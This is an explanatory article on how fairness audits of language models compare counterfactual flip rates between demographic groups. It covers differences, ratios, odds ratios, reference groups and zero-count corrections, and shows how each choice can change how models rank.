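# Comparing Counterfactual Flip Rates Between Groups in Language Models: Differences, Ratios and Normalised Measures

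## What is a counterfactual flip rate, and how can groups differ in it?

A counterfactual flip rate is the share of cases in which a language model changes its decision when only a cue to a person's group changes. Researchers use it to audit models that screen job applicants, score employees, triage patients or check facts. The auditor writes two versions of each case, such as one with a man's name and one with a woman's, runs the model on both, and counts how often the decisions differ.

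Most auditors also want to know whether the model treats one group worse than another, so they compare rates between groups. They may subtract one rate from the other, divide one by the other, or scale the gap by some third quantity. These methods can rank the same models differently. Which method makes sense depends on what the rates measure, and the usual flip rate does not measure anything about a particular group.

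### Pairs, flips and rates

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, begin from a hiring example. A model reads a résumé from "James Smith" and recommends an interview. The same résumé from "Jamal Washington" gets no recommendation. As a prompt, such a test might read:

> Applicant: James Smith. Six years as a network engineer, two certifications, one gap of eight months. Answer "interview" or "do not interview".

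The second prompt puts "Jamal Washington" in place of "James Smith" and leaves everything else alone. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair. If the model answers "interview" to one and "do not interview" to the other, the pair is a flip. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of pairs:

FR = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

Here xᵢ is the i-th original prompt, xᵢ′ is its edited version, f gives the model's decision, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. Some flips would occur even if the auditor sent the same prompt twice, so the rate does not reflect only the effect of the name.

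Real documents often contain several cues (a name, pronouns, a form of address), and Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, extended the swap from single words to several together. Researchers also differ in how they combine results from more than two versions. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, average over all pairs of versions. They had 18 models grade 3,000 call-centre transcripts and found flip rates from 5.4% to 13.0%. That range reflects more than demographic changes, because only four of their thirteen dimensions concern the agent's identity, while the others vary features such as past performance scores and politeness.

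*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) reports both pairwise disagreement rates and how often any version disagrees. The researchers asked six models whether 8,243 political statements were true or false, giving the speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms. For Llama-3.2 3B, a small model, two versions disagreed on 23.1% to 23.6% of statements, depending on the pair, while the three versions did not all agree on 35.13%. Both figures describe the same answers, so comparing one audit's pairwise rate with another's any-version rate would show a gap that comes from the counting method.

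### A changed name is not a changed person

A name swap does not meet the stricter meaning of "counterfactual" used in the fairness literature. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Group membership affects where people live, what they earn and what they buy, so these would change in that world along with the name.

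Their definition needs a causal model with a protected attribute A, other observed features X, and background factors U that A does not cause. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A could take. To work out the right-hand side, one infers U from what one observes about the person, sets A to a′, and then recomputes everything that A influences, including X, before making the prediction.

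Their example involves a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. We can write the preference for red as X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and consider two pricing rules.

- The insurer prices by car colour alone. Editing the race field and leaving the car red changes nothing, so a swap test finds no problem. In the causal counterfactual the car changes along with the race, and so does the price. The rule is unfair.
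- The insurer prices by inferred aggressiveness, (X − αA)/β. Editing the race field alone now moves the price, so a swap test raises an alarm. In the causal counterfactual X moves with A, the two changes cancel, and the price stays put. The rule is fair.

Kusner and colleagues show that in the linear case an ordinary regression on both race and colour is equivalent to the second rule. So a rule can pass a swap test but fail the causal criterion, or the reverse.

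Auditors of language models have reason to settle for the swap because there is no agreed causal model of how race shapes a résumé. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) warn in *FlipTest* that conclusions from an inaccurate causal model may mislead. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) defends the causal definition but grants that it inherits all the demands of a proper account of causality. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) named the narrower test counterfactual token fairness and stressed that they edit identity words in a text, not anyone's identity. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues likewise describe their measure as one of consistency and explicitly claim no formal causal property for it.

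Other researchers use the older term "counterfactual fairness" for the newer test. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as unchanged output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. In audits of language models, the term probably has this looser sense.

A low flip rate therefore does not show that a model is fair, since the model may still respond to a postcode or school associated with the group. *Belief-Sim* (2026) makes this point about its own flip rates, and adds that flips are not always a sign of stereotyping. Some flips are correct. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a toxicity filter is right to treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult.

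A first name can signal ethnicity, language and culture as well as gender, which is why Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, explicitly label the people in their prompts as male or female. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes both name and gender in its main test, but only one of them in each of two further tests. The first changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The second replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another Black woman's name, and keeps the gender the same.

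The choice of cue can reverse a finding. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect and explicit labels across nine combinations of task and model. The direction of the gap found with a single cue differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These gaps were in outcomes, not flip rates, but flip rates depend on the same cues.

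### Flip rates that measure something else

The term "flip rate" is also used for quantities unrelated to groups. In research on explanations, the purpose of an edit is to change the label. *iFlip* (2026) therefore scores edits by a "label flipping rate", where higher is better, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats edits that flip the label as more informative.

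In research on model updates, the two decisions come from two models given the same prompt. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses "negative flip rate" for the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) still uses the term. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) and *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) count flips between a model and compressed copies of it. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) derive the chance that one person's prediction flips among equally accurate models. That chance can differ by group, but the person's details stay the same.

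Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, study how often models change an answer when a user pushes back. They object that a single flip rate combines cases where a model corrects a mistake with cases where it gives up a right answer. The demographic flip rate has much the same problem.

### One number for two groups

The flip rate from version A to version B equals the flip rate from B to A, for every model and dataset, because the term 1[f(x) ≠ f(x′)] has the same value in either order. For example, if changing James to Jamal changes the model's decision, so does changing Jamal to James. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues build this symmetry into their formula by summing over unordered pairs of identities.

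A 12% flip rate between white and Black names does not show which group fares worse. Calculating a difference or a ratio requires two rates, one for each group. Researchers obtain these by comparing each identity with a neutral version, by separating the records of each real group, or by sorting the flips according to which group they hurt. These methods answer different questions, so if an audit reports "the flip rate for women" without naming its method, the phrase could refer to any of them.

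### Each identity against a neutral version

Each group can have its own flip rate if there is a third version of the prompt with no group cue. F_A is then the share of cases in which the A version and the neutral version get different decisions, and F_B is the corresponding share for B. Liu and colleagues have data for this from prompts in which two people each propose a different course of action and the model has to support one. Averaged over seven models, marking both people as male changed 5.96% of decisions relative to the unmarked version, and marking both as female changed 6.38%.

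The difficulty is the neutral version itself. "Actor" looks neutral, but many readers will picture a man, and Chalehchaleh and colleagues excluded job titles of that kind from their test. Their results for GPT-4.1 Mini show how much can depend on the baseline. With three versions and a yes-or-no verdict, any disagreement has exactly one odd version out. For this model the odd one out was the neutral version on 7.42% of statements, the male version on 3.01% and the female version on 3.47%. A pairwise flip rate is the sum of two of these figures:

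- neutral against male: 7.42 + 3.01 = 10.43%
- neutral against female: 7.42 + 3.47 = 10.89%
- male against female: 3.01 + 3.47 = 6.48%

In both neutral-baseline rates, most flips occur on statements where the male and female versions produced the same result. Those flips are a response to any mention of gender, or to some quirk of the neutral wording. They do not distinguish men from women, and the gap between the two rates is only 0.46 points.

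F_A does not measure the direction of flips either. If the word "female" turned 50 rejections into offers, the rate for women would be the same as if it had turned 50 offers into rejections. A higher flip rate for a group therefore does not necessarily mean that the model treats that group worse.

*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) also uses neutral text for comparison, but starts from real internet comments about Muslims, Jews, transgender people or gay people. A language model rewrites each comment to remove the reference to the group, so "Some people are born transgender" becomes "Some people are born left-handed". Each group has its own set of comments, so a gap between two groups could come from the comments as much as from the identities.

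### Each group's own records

*EQUITRIAGE* uses that mixture deliberately, swapping the gender in patient vignettes both from female to male and from male to female. An auditor can compute separate flip rates for the women's and men's vignettes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 vignettes describe women and 600 describe men, and that 64 of the women's and 56 of the men's flip. The flip rates are 16% for women and 9.3% for men. The pooled rate is their average weighted by group size, which is 120 in 1,000, or 12%.

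This comparison comes closest to measuring whose outcomes depend more on the cue in the population that the model will serve. But it cannot show that the cue alone causes the gap, because the two sets of records differ in other ways. In the fact-checking data of Chalehchaleh and colleagues, 43.8% of the statements whose speakers originally had male job titles were false, compared with 57.3% for female titles. Five of the six models were also more sensitive to gender cues on true statements than on false ones, by up to 8 percentage points. With an 8-point difference, the larger share of true statements would make the flip rate about 1 point higher for the male-titled records (13.5% of 8), even if the cue worked identically on both sets.

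Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*, also subtract one group's flip rate from the other's, but they define a flip differently. They take people whom a model has refused, say for a loan, and alter their financial details until the model approves them. A flip occurs when a second classifier assigns the altered profile to the other group, for instance when it labels a woman's profile as a man's. They compute the rate separately for the privileged and unprivileged groups and look for a difference near zero. The result is a gap between groups, but the rates measure how often the predicted group changes rather than how often the decision does.

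### Flips sorted by whom they hurt

The remaining method requires a decision with a favourable and an unfavourable outcome, but it doesn't require a neutral version or real group membership. In an example with 1,000 pairs, "yes" is the favourable decision.

| | B version: yes | B version: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version: yes | 300 | 40 (c) | 340 |
| A version: no | 80 (b) | 580 | 660 |
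| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

In 80 pairs only the B version got a yes. These flips go against group A, and their number is b. In 40 pairs only the A version got a yes, and their number is c. Everything else follows, with n for the number of pairs:

- Flip rate: (b + c)/n = 120/1,000 = 12%
- Selection rate of A: (300 + c)/n = 340/1,000 = 34%
- Selection rate of B: (300 + b)/n = 380/1,000 = 38%
- Net difference: (b − c)/n = 40/1,000 = 4 percentage points
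- Direction ratio: b/c = 80/40 = 2

A group's selection rate is the share of its versions that get the favourable decision. Both groups' rates include the 300 pairs with two yeses, so those pairs cancel in the subtraction and the gap comes entirely from the flips. In any such table, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the selection-rate gap is (b − c)/n. These two figures are enough to recover b/n = (12% + 4%)/2 = 8% and c/n = (12% − 4%)/2 = 4%.

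If b and c are both 60, the flip rate is still 12%, but each version gets a yes in 36% of cases, so the net difference is zero and the direction ratio is 1. If b = 120 and c = 0, the flip rate is again 12%, but the net difference is 12 points. The net disadvantage can therefore be anywhere from zero to the flip rate.

Inferring a flip rate from selection rates is just as unreliable. Selection rates of 34% and 38% are consistent with a flip rate of 4% if every flip goes against A, and with a flip rate of 72% if no application gets a yes in both versions. An auditor who looks only at selection rates can therefore miss a very unstable model.

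Knowing b and c is also not enough to determine the neutral-baseline rates. If the neutral version of each of the 1,000 prompts always got the same decision as the B version, F_A would be 12% and F_B would be zero. If it always matched the A version, F_A would be zero and F_B would be 12%, but the disadvantage to A would be 4 points in both cases.

Published audits contain both patterns. Liu and colleagues swapped the genders of the two people in each prompt and recorded which person's proposal the model supported. Qwen3-14B and Llama3.1-8B flipped at nearly the same rate, 9.42% and 9.71%. But 98.53% of the first model's flips favoured the woman's proposal, against 68.81% of the second's. Multiplying the flip rate by the difference between the two directions gives the net advantage:

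- Qwen3-14B: 9.42% × (0.9853 − 0.0147) = 9.1 points
- Llama3.1-8B: 9.71% × (0.6881 − 0.3119) = 3.7 points

These match the separately reported gaps in support, and the same multiplication also reproduces the gaps for the other five models. Judged on flip rates alone, the model with the much larger tilt looks slightly better.

In the fact-checking study, Llama-3.2 3B changed its verdict on 23.6% of statements between the male and female versions, with a net asymmetry of only 2.2 points. That means about 12.9% of statements flipped one way and 10.7% the other. Chalehchaleh and colleagues call the first kind of problem instability and the second directionality. (They also report conditional flip rates, which divide by the decisions that began on one side.)

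Housing researchers sorted paired results this way before chatbots were audited. In a paired test, two people with matching qualifications but of different race ask about the same home. *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), from the US housing department (HUD), distinguishes a gross measure, the share of tests that favour the white tester, from a net measure, which subtracts the share favouring the minority tester. A National Academies volume on measuring housing discrimination defines the gross measure the same way. In the table's notation, the gross measure is b/n and the net measure is (b − c)/n. In the 2012 study, according to figures reproduced by the NLIHC, a US housing coalition, agents told the white tester about more rental units in 27.5% of tests and the Black tester about more in 18.5%, so the gross measure was 27.5% and the net measure was 9 points.

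The 2012 study preferred the net measure because "gross measures reflect a lot of random differences in treatment". *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* points out that the subtraction assumes tests favouring the minority tester reflect only random differences. If some of them reflect real preferences, the subtraction cancels real discrimination in one direction against real discrimination in the other, and HUD accepts that net measures can understate the total.

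The same worry applies when b = c = 60. Sixty applications lose a yes under an A name and a different 60 lose it under a B name, and the two sets may differ systematically. Black and colleagues designed *FlipTest* to look for such differences. It matches each member of one group with a similar member of the other, then separates those who do better than their counterpart from those who do worse. They prove that, with exact matching, the better-off and worse-off sets are the same size if and only if the groups have equal selection rates, which is the b = c case.

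They then tried it, with approximate matching, on a hiring model trained to equalise hiring rates. The model hired 30% of women and 27% of men, which looks close to even. Among 10,000 women, it hired 1,215 whose male counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired. Those 715 women tended to have more work experience and shorter hair than the average woman. The model was using hair length as a stand-in for gender.

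## What do a difference and a ratio say about the same two flip rates?

The difference and the ratio of two groups' flip rates can give very different pictures of the gap between the groups. In an invented example, Model 1 has a flip rate of 4% for group A and 2% for group B, while Model 2 has a rate of 42% for A and 40% for B.

The difference between the two flip rates is 2 percentage points for both models. The ratio is 4/2 = 2.0 for model 1 and 42/40 = 1.05 for model 2. The models are equally uneven by the difference, but model 1 is much more uneven by the ratio.

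*EQUITRIAGE* reports a real pair much like this one. It sorted the flips from its gender swap by the patients' race, which the swap left unchanged. Gemini-3-Flash changed its triage level for 10.9% of white patients and 12.8% of Black patients. For Nemotron-3-Super, the rates were 43.1% and 45.0%. The difference is 1.9 points for both models, but the ratio is 1.17 for Gemini-3-Flash and 1.04 for Nemotron-3-Super.

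### Extra flips and relative frequency

The difference between two flip rates shows how many extra flips one group has for a given number of cases. In 1,000 cases from each group, model 1 flips 40 decisions for group A and 20 for group B, while model 2 flips 420 for A and 400 for B. With both models, group A has 20 extra flips per 1,000 cases. If a company used either model to screen 50,000 applicants from group A, about 1,000 more decisions would change with the cue than if those applicants had group B's flip rate.

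Such counts apply only to cases like those in the audit. *EQUITRIAGE* also gives some results per 1,000 cases, but warns that they are not estimates of harm to real patients. One reason for caution is that the most urgent cases make up 16.8% of its sample but only 5.9% of the hospital records from which the sample was drawn.

The ratio gives relative frequency. A case from group A is twice as likely to flip as a case from group B under model 1, and 5% more likely under model 2. If group A's rate fell to group B's, 20 of its 40 flips would disappear under model 1, or half, and 20 of its 420 flips would disappear under model 2, or less than 5%.

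Medical statisticians call these measures the risk difference and the risk ratio, and have long pointed out that neither shows the underlying rates. A difference of 2 percentage points could be a change from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical trials. *What's the Risk* points out that the ratio is 2 both for 0.2% against 0.1% and for 90% against 45%.

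It is best to publish both rates, because readers can calculate every other measure from them. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (Shannin and Brumback, 2022) makes this its main recommendation, and cites a review of 222 medical papers, 35% of which did not report the underlying risks anywhere.

### Which rate goes on top

Swapping the two groups changes only the sign of the difference between their flip rates, but it turns the ratio into its reciprocal, so auditors need a rule for which rate to divide by which.

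One option is to fix a reference group and divide every other group's rate by that group's rate. Model 1 has a ratio of 2.0 with B as the reference and 0.5 with A as the reference. This form shows which group has the higher rate, but with three or more groups, the choice of reference changes how the gaps look. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial with an invented hiring dataset, gives selection rates of 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants. If men are the reference, the ratios are 0.66 for women and 0.48 for non-binary applicants. If women are the reference, they are 1.52 for men and 0.73 for non-binary applicants.

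Another option is to divide the smaller rate by the larger, whichever group it belongs to, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a Python library for fairness testing, does this for selection rates, dividing the lowest rate in any group by the highest. It also gives the difference between the two. For the hiring data, the ratio is 0.48 and the difference is 0.12. Neither number shows which groups are being compared or what their rates are, a limitation the tutorial notes for the difference.

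*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the smaller-over-larger ratio from 1, so that 0 means equality, as it does for the difference. The result, called the ratio index, is 0.5 for model 1 and 0.048 for model 2, the same shares of group A's flips as above.

A third option is to take the logarithm of the ratio. Ratios run from 0 to infinity with equality at 1, so gaps in one direction all fall between 0 and 1 while gaps in the other can take any value above 1, which distorts averages. If group A flips twice as often as B on one task and half as often on another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. These are opposite gaps of equal size, but their average is 1.25, which suggests that A flips more often. Their natural logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero, the logarithm of 1. Higgins and colleagues give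 the same example for medical trials, where analysts normally work with logarithms for this reason. Reversing the groups changes only the sign of the log ratio. The log ratio is 0.69 for model 1 and 0.05 for model 2.

### Odds

Some audits compare odds instead of rates. The odds of a flip are the number of flips divided by the number of unchanged decisions, or F/(1 − F) for a flip rate F. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

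OR = [F_A/(1 − F_A)] / [F_B/(1 − F_B)]

In 1,000 cases from group A, model 1 has 40 flips and 960 unchanged decisions, so the odds of a flip are 40/960 = 0.0417. For group B, the odds are 20/980 = 0.0204. The odds ratio is about 2.04. For model 2, the odds are 420/580 = 0.724 for group A and 400/600 = 0.667 for group B, and the odds ratio is about 1.09.

Audits often use odds because of their statistical method. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with log-odds, and its coefficient for group membership is the logarithm of the odds ratio (0.71 for model 1 and 0.08 for model 2). The direction ratio is also an odds, since it is the odds that a flip goes against A.

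The odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when flips are rare, because nearly all decisions are unchanged in both groups, but it is further from 1 than the ratio of rates when flips are common. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* illustrates this with a trial of subsidised malaria tests. With the subsidy, 73.8% of people with fever took a test, compared with 51% without it. The ratio of rates is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. Reading the odds ratio as "2.7 times as likely" must be wrong, since 2.7 times 51% is 138%. Higgins and colleagues call this misreading "quite common" in published medical research.

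### What 0.8 and 1.25 mean

Auditors often borrow a ratio of 0.8 from a US guideline on hiring and treat it as the limit of acceptable inequality. How much inequality this limit allows depends on which rate they put in the numerator.

If group A flips in 5% of cases and group B in 4%, A's rate is 25% higher than B's (a ratio of 1.25), and B's is 20% lower than A's (a ratio of 0.8). An auditor who accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 would pass this model when dividing B's rate by A's but fail it when dividing A's by B's. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 0.80 and its reciprocal, 1.25, as the limits.

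A ratio of 0.8 can also be good or bad for group A, depending on what it compares. A's decisions flip less often than B's if the ratio is A's flip rate over B's, but more often if it is A's share of unchanged decisions over B's.

The two versions also set very different limits. The table gives the flip rates group A could have if the auditor accepts any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25.

| Ratio of A to B | A's permitted flip rate if B's is 2% | A's permitted flip rate if B's is 40% |
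|---|---|---|
| Flip rates | 1.6% to 2.5% | 32% to 50% |
| Shares of unchanged decisions | 0% to 21.6% | 25% to 52% |
| Odds of a flip | 1.6% to 2.5% | 34.8% to 45.5% |

If group B's flip rate is 2%, the model's decisions could flip more than ten times as often for group A and still satisfy the limit on unchanged decisions. Model 1 would fail the limit on flip rates but pass the one on unchanged decisions.

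Watson and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of medical AI. Suppose a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another. The ratio of detection rates is exactly 0.8, but the model misses 5 cancers in the first group and 24 in the second, a ratio of 4.8. They think such a model would probably be unacceptable, and suggest that auditors first decide how many extra missed cases are tolerable and then calculate the ratio from that number.

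### Counting unchanged decisions

A flip rate of 4% is equivalent to a stability rate of 96%, and an auditor could reasonably report either. The choice can reverse the ranking of two models, even though the underlying results are the same.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates, A and B | 4%, 2% | 42%, 40% |
| Unchanged decisions, A and B | 96%, 98% | 58%, 60% |
| Difference in flip rates | 2 points | 2 points |
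| Difference in unchanged decisions | −2 points | −2 points |
| Ratio of flip rates | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Ratio of unchanged decisions | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Odds ratio for flips | 2.04 | 1.09 |
| Odds ratio for unchanged decisions | 0.49 | 0.92 |

Model 1 is much more unequal than model 2 by the ratio of flip rates. Model 2 is slightly more unequal by the ratio of unchanged decisions, because 0.97 is further from 1 than 0.98. The gap is 2 points in both models, but its relative size depends on the rate it is compared with. In model 1, it is 100% of the 2% flip rate and about 2% of the 98% rate of unchanged decisions. In model 2, it is 5% of the 40% flip rate and about 3.3% of the 60% rate of unchanged decisions.

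The ranking of the two models in *EQUITRIAGE* reverses in the same way. Gemini-3-Flash has the larger ratio of flip rates, but Nemotron-3-Super is more unequal when the ratio is calculated from unchanged decisions. Gemini's decision stayed the same for 87.2% of Black patients and 89.1% of white patients, a ratio of 0.979. Nemotron's ratio is 55.0/56.9 = 0.967.

The difference keeps its size whichever outcome the auditor counts, because (1 − F_A) − (1 − F_B) = −(F_A − F_B). The odds ratio turns into its reciprocal, so its logarithm also keeps its size. The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

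OR = (F_A/F_B) × [(1 − F_B)/(1 − F_A)]

The first factor in the odds ratio is the ratio of flip rates, and the second is group B's share of unchanged decisions divided by group A's. Their product is 2.00 × 1.021 = 2.04 for model 1 and 1.05 × 1.034 = 1.09 for model 2. When flips are rare, the second factor is close to 1, so the odds ratio is close to the ratio of flip rates.

The difference and the odds ratio can disagree even though both are symmetric. Shannin and Brumback compared death rates among people with COVID-19 in Mexico and Italy in mid-2020, ignoring other differences between the countries for illustration. The rates were 7.5% in Mexico and 0.9% in Italy for people in their forties, and 25.3% and 10.6% for people in their sixties. The ratio of death rates was larger for the younger group (8.33 against 2.39), and so was the odds ratio (8.93 against 2.86). The difference was larger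 for the older group (14.7 points against 6.6), and so was the ratio of survival rates. A health ministry trying to help the worse-affected age group could therefore have justified choosing either one.

Shannin and Brumback prove that if the ratios for both outcomes agree on which of two comparisons shows the larger effect, the difference and the odds ratio agree with them. An auditor can therefore calculate the ratio of flip rates and the ratio of unchanged decisions, and needs to consider the choice of measure only if the two conflict. Shannin and Brumback also show that all the measures agree five times out of six when the four rates are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real audits are unlikely to match that figure, since flip rates are not spread evenly.

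When the two ratios conflict, Higgins and colleagues, writing about medical statistics, suggest counting the rarer outcome as a rule of thumb. They also say it is often convenient to count the outcome that represents a change. In most audits, both suggestions mean counting flips. But flips are not always the rarer outcome. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 12.0% to 57.5%. An auditor who always counted the rarer outcome would count flips for the original prompt and unchanged decisions for the step-by-step prompt, so the two ratios would not be comparable.

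An older proposal comes from Mindel Sheps, a physician and statistician who asked in 1958 whether to count the living or the dead. Her answer, as Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*, was to compare bad outcomes when a treatment lowers the risk and good outcomes when it raises the risk. For example, a vaccine can only help people who would otherwise catch the disease, so the natural comparison is between the numbers who fall ill. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise live, so there it is between the numbers who survive. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, show that her preferred ratio stays constant across populations under certain conditions, including that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone.

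Her rule needs an untreated state to start from, but neither demographic group is the untreated version of the other. We therefore have to choose a reference group, and that choice determines which outcome we compare. If B is the reference, group A's flip rate is higher, so we compare the rates of unchanged decisions. A's rate is about 2% lower than B's under model 1 and 3.3% lower under model 2, so model 2 looks worse. If A is the reference, group B's flip rate is lower, so we compare flip rates. B's rate is 50% lower than A's under model 1 and 4.8% lower under model 2, so model 1 looks worse.

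### When a group has no flips

Suppose an audit with 1,000 cases per group finds four flips for group A and none for group B. The difference is 0.4 percentage points. The ratio of A's rate to B's and the odds ratio are both undefined because B's rate is zero.

Putting the smaller rate on top avoids the division by zero, but the ratio is then 0 and the ratio index is 1, its maximum, whether group A has four flips or 400. If neither group has any flips, the ratio is 0/0. Yeh and colleagues set the index to 0 in that case, which treats the groups as equal. Reviewers of medical trials usually leave such a study out when they pool ratios, on the grounds that it contains no information about relative risk. The ratio of unchanged decisions is still defined when a group has no flips. With four flips in group A and none in group B, it is 99.6/100 = 0.996.

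The usual fix is to add ½ to each of the four counts (flips and unchanged decisions in both groups), which makes the ratio 4.5/0.5 = 9. But ½ is only a convention, and the size of the ratio depends mostly on the constant chosen. With the same data, adding 1 gives 5/1 = 5, and adding 0.1 gives 4.1/0.1 = 41.

When the groups differ in size, the constant can even reverse the direction of the comparison, because adding half a flip raises the rate more in a smaller sample. Suppose the four flips come from 1,000 cases in group A, while group B has no flips in 100 cases. After the correction, the rates are 4.5/1,001 = 0.45% for A and 0.5/101 = 0.50% for B. The ratio of A to B is 0.91, so B appears to flip more often even though it had no flips.

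If both groups already have flips, the constant pulls the ratio towards 1. Model 1 with 100 cases per group would have four flips for A and two for B. Adding ½ to each count reduces the ratio from 2.0 to 4.5/2.5 = 1.8. The correction is unnecessary here, but software that adds it by default may still do so whenever some other count is zero.

Ades (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, criticises medical reviewers for adding the constant ½ where they do not need it. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines several studies by adding up their numerators and denominators separately before dividing, so a zero in one study needs no correction as long as the others have events. Many reviews added ½ anyway because their software did it automatically. Ades cites a finding that this distorted the odds ratio by 25% or more in about 30% of cases. Auditors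 who test a model on several kinds of job or document could pool their results by the same method. If group B has no flips anywhere, pooling does not help, and the counts themselves (four in 1,000 against none in 1,000) are clearer than a ratio that depends on a constant.

### Floors and ceilings

Flip rates must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits both the difference and the ratio. If group B's rate is F_B, the ratio of A's rate to B's cannot exceed 1/F_B. This limit is 1/0.02 = 50 for model 1 and 1/0.40 = 2.5 for model 2, which group A would reach only if all its decisions flipped. If a model flips more than half the time for both groups, its ratio must be below 2. Models that flip often can therefore achieve low ratios more easily, so ranking models by ratio alone favours them.

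The difference has the opposite weakness, because it must be small when both rates are low. If neither group's rate is above 4%, the difference cannot exceed 4 points, even if all the flips fall on one group. Every such model would therefore meet a 5-point limit on the difference.

The odds ratio has no such ceiling. As long as group B's rate is neither 0% nor 100%, group A's odds can be any multiple of B's. But equal odds ratios can correspond to very different numbers of extra flips. With an odds ratio of 2.04, group A's rate is 2 points higher than B's if B's rate is 2%, but about 18 points higher if B's rate is 40%.

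The limits cause more trouble when auditors carry a result over to new cases. Suppose someone measures model 1 on clear, detailed résumés, where the rates are 4% and 2%, and wants to predict group A's rate on vague ones, where B's rate is 60%. Each measure gives a different prediction:

- If the difference stays at 2 points, A's rate will be 62%.
- If the ratio of flip rates stays at 2.0, A's rate will be 120%, which is impossible.
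- If the ratio of unchanged decisions stays at 0.98, A's rate will be 60.8%.
- If the odds ratio stays at 2.04, A's rate will be 75.4%.

The difference can also predict an impossible rate, in its case one below zero. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a treatment that lowers risk by 10 percentage points would take a group with a starting risk of 7% to −3%. Only the odds ratio always predicts a possible rate, but that prediction can still be wrong. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that researchers should choose a measure mainly on evidence that it stays constant across populations. The audit of the clear résumés cannot provide that evidence, because all four measures fit its two rates exactly.

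## Can differences and ratios disagree about which model is fairer?

A difference and a ratio can rank two models in opposite orders, and a short piece of algebra shows when this happens. Call the larger of two groups' flip rates F_max and the smaller F_min. Yeh and colleagues take the definition of the ratio index and put both terms over the same denominator:

ratio index = 1 − F_min/F_max = (F_max − F_min)/F_max

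The ratio index is the absolute difference divided by the larger rate. Models 1 and 2 both have a difference of 0.02, but their indices are very different because that difference is divided by 0.04 for one and by 0.42 for the other.

The ratio index is never smaller than the difference, because it divides the difference by the larger rate, which cannot exceed 1. The two are equal only if the groups have the same rate or the larger rate is 1.

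Differences and ratios rank two models in opposite orders when one model has the larger difference but its F_max is larger by an even greater factor. Suppose one model has flip rates of 45% and 40%, and another has 10% and 7%. The first model's difference is 5 points, about 1.7 times the second's 3 points, but its F_max is 4.5 times as large. The first model therefore looks less fair by the difference but fairer by the ratio index, which is 0.11 for the first model and 0.30 for the second.

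### What a tolerance guarantees

Yeh and colleagues draw a conclusion about tolerances, the limits that an auditor sets on acceptable inequality. If a model's ratio index is at most 0.1, its difference is at most 0.1 too. The reverse does not hold. Flip rates of 10% and 0% satisfy a limit of 0.1 on the difference, but their ratio index is 1, the worst possible value. (The paper extends the guarantee to difference limits tighter than the ratio limit, which must be a slip. Rates of 100% and 80% have an index of 0.2 and a difference of 0.2, so they would break any tighter limit on the difference.)

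In this sense the ratio is the stricter measure, but only if the auditor uses the same number for both limits. In practice the numbers usually differ. An auditor might allow a difference of up to 5 percentage points, or a ratio as low as 0.8, which is a ratio index of 0.2. The ratio limit allows a difference of up to 20% of the larger rate, so it is stricter than the 5-point limit when the larger rate is below 25% and looser when it is above 25%.

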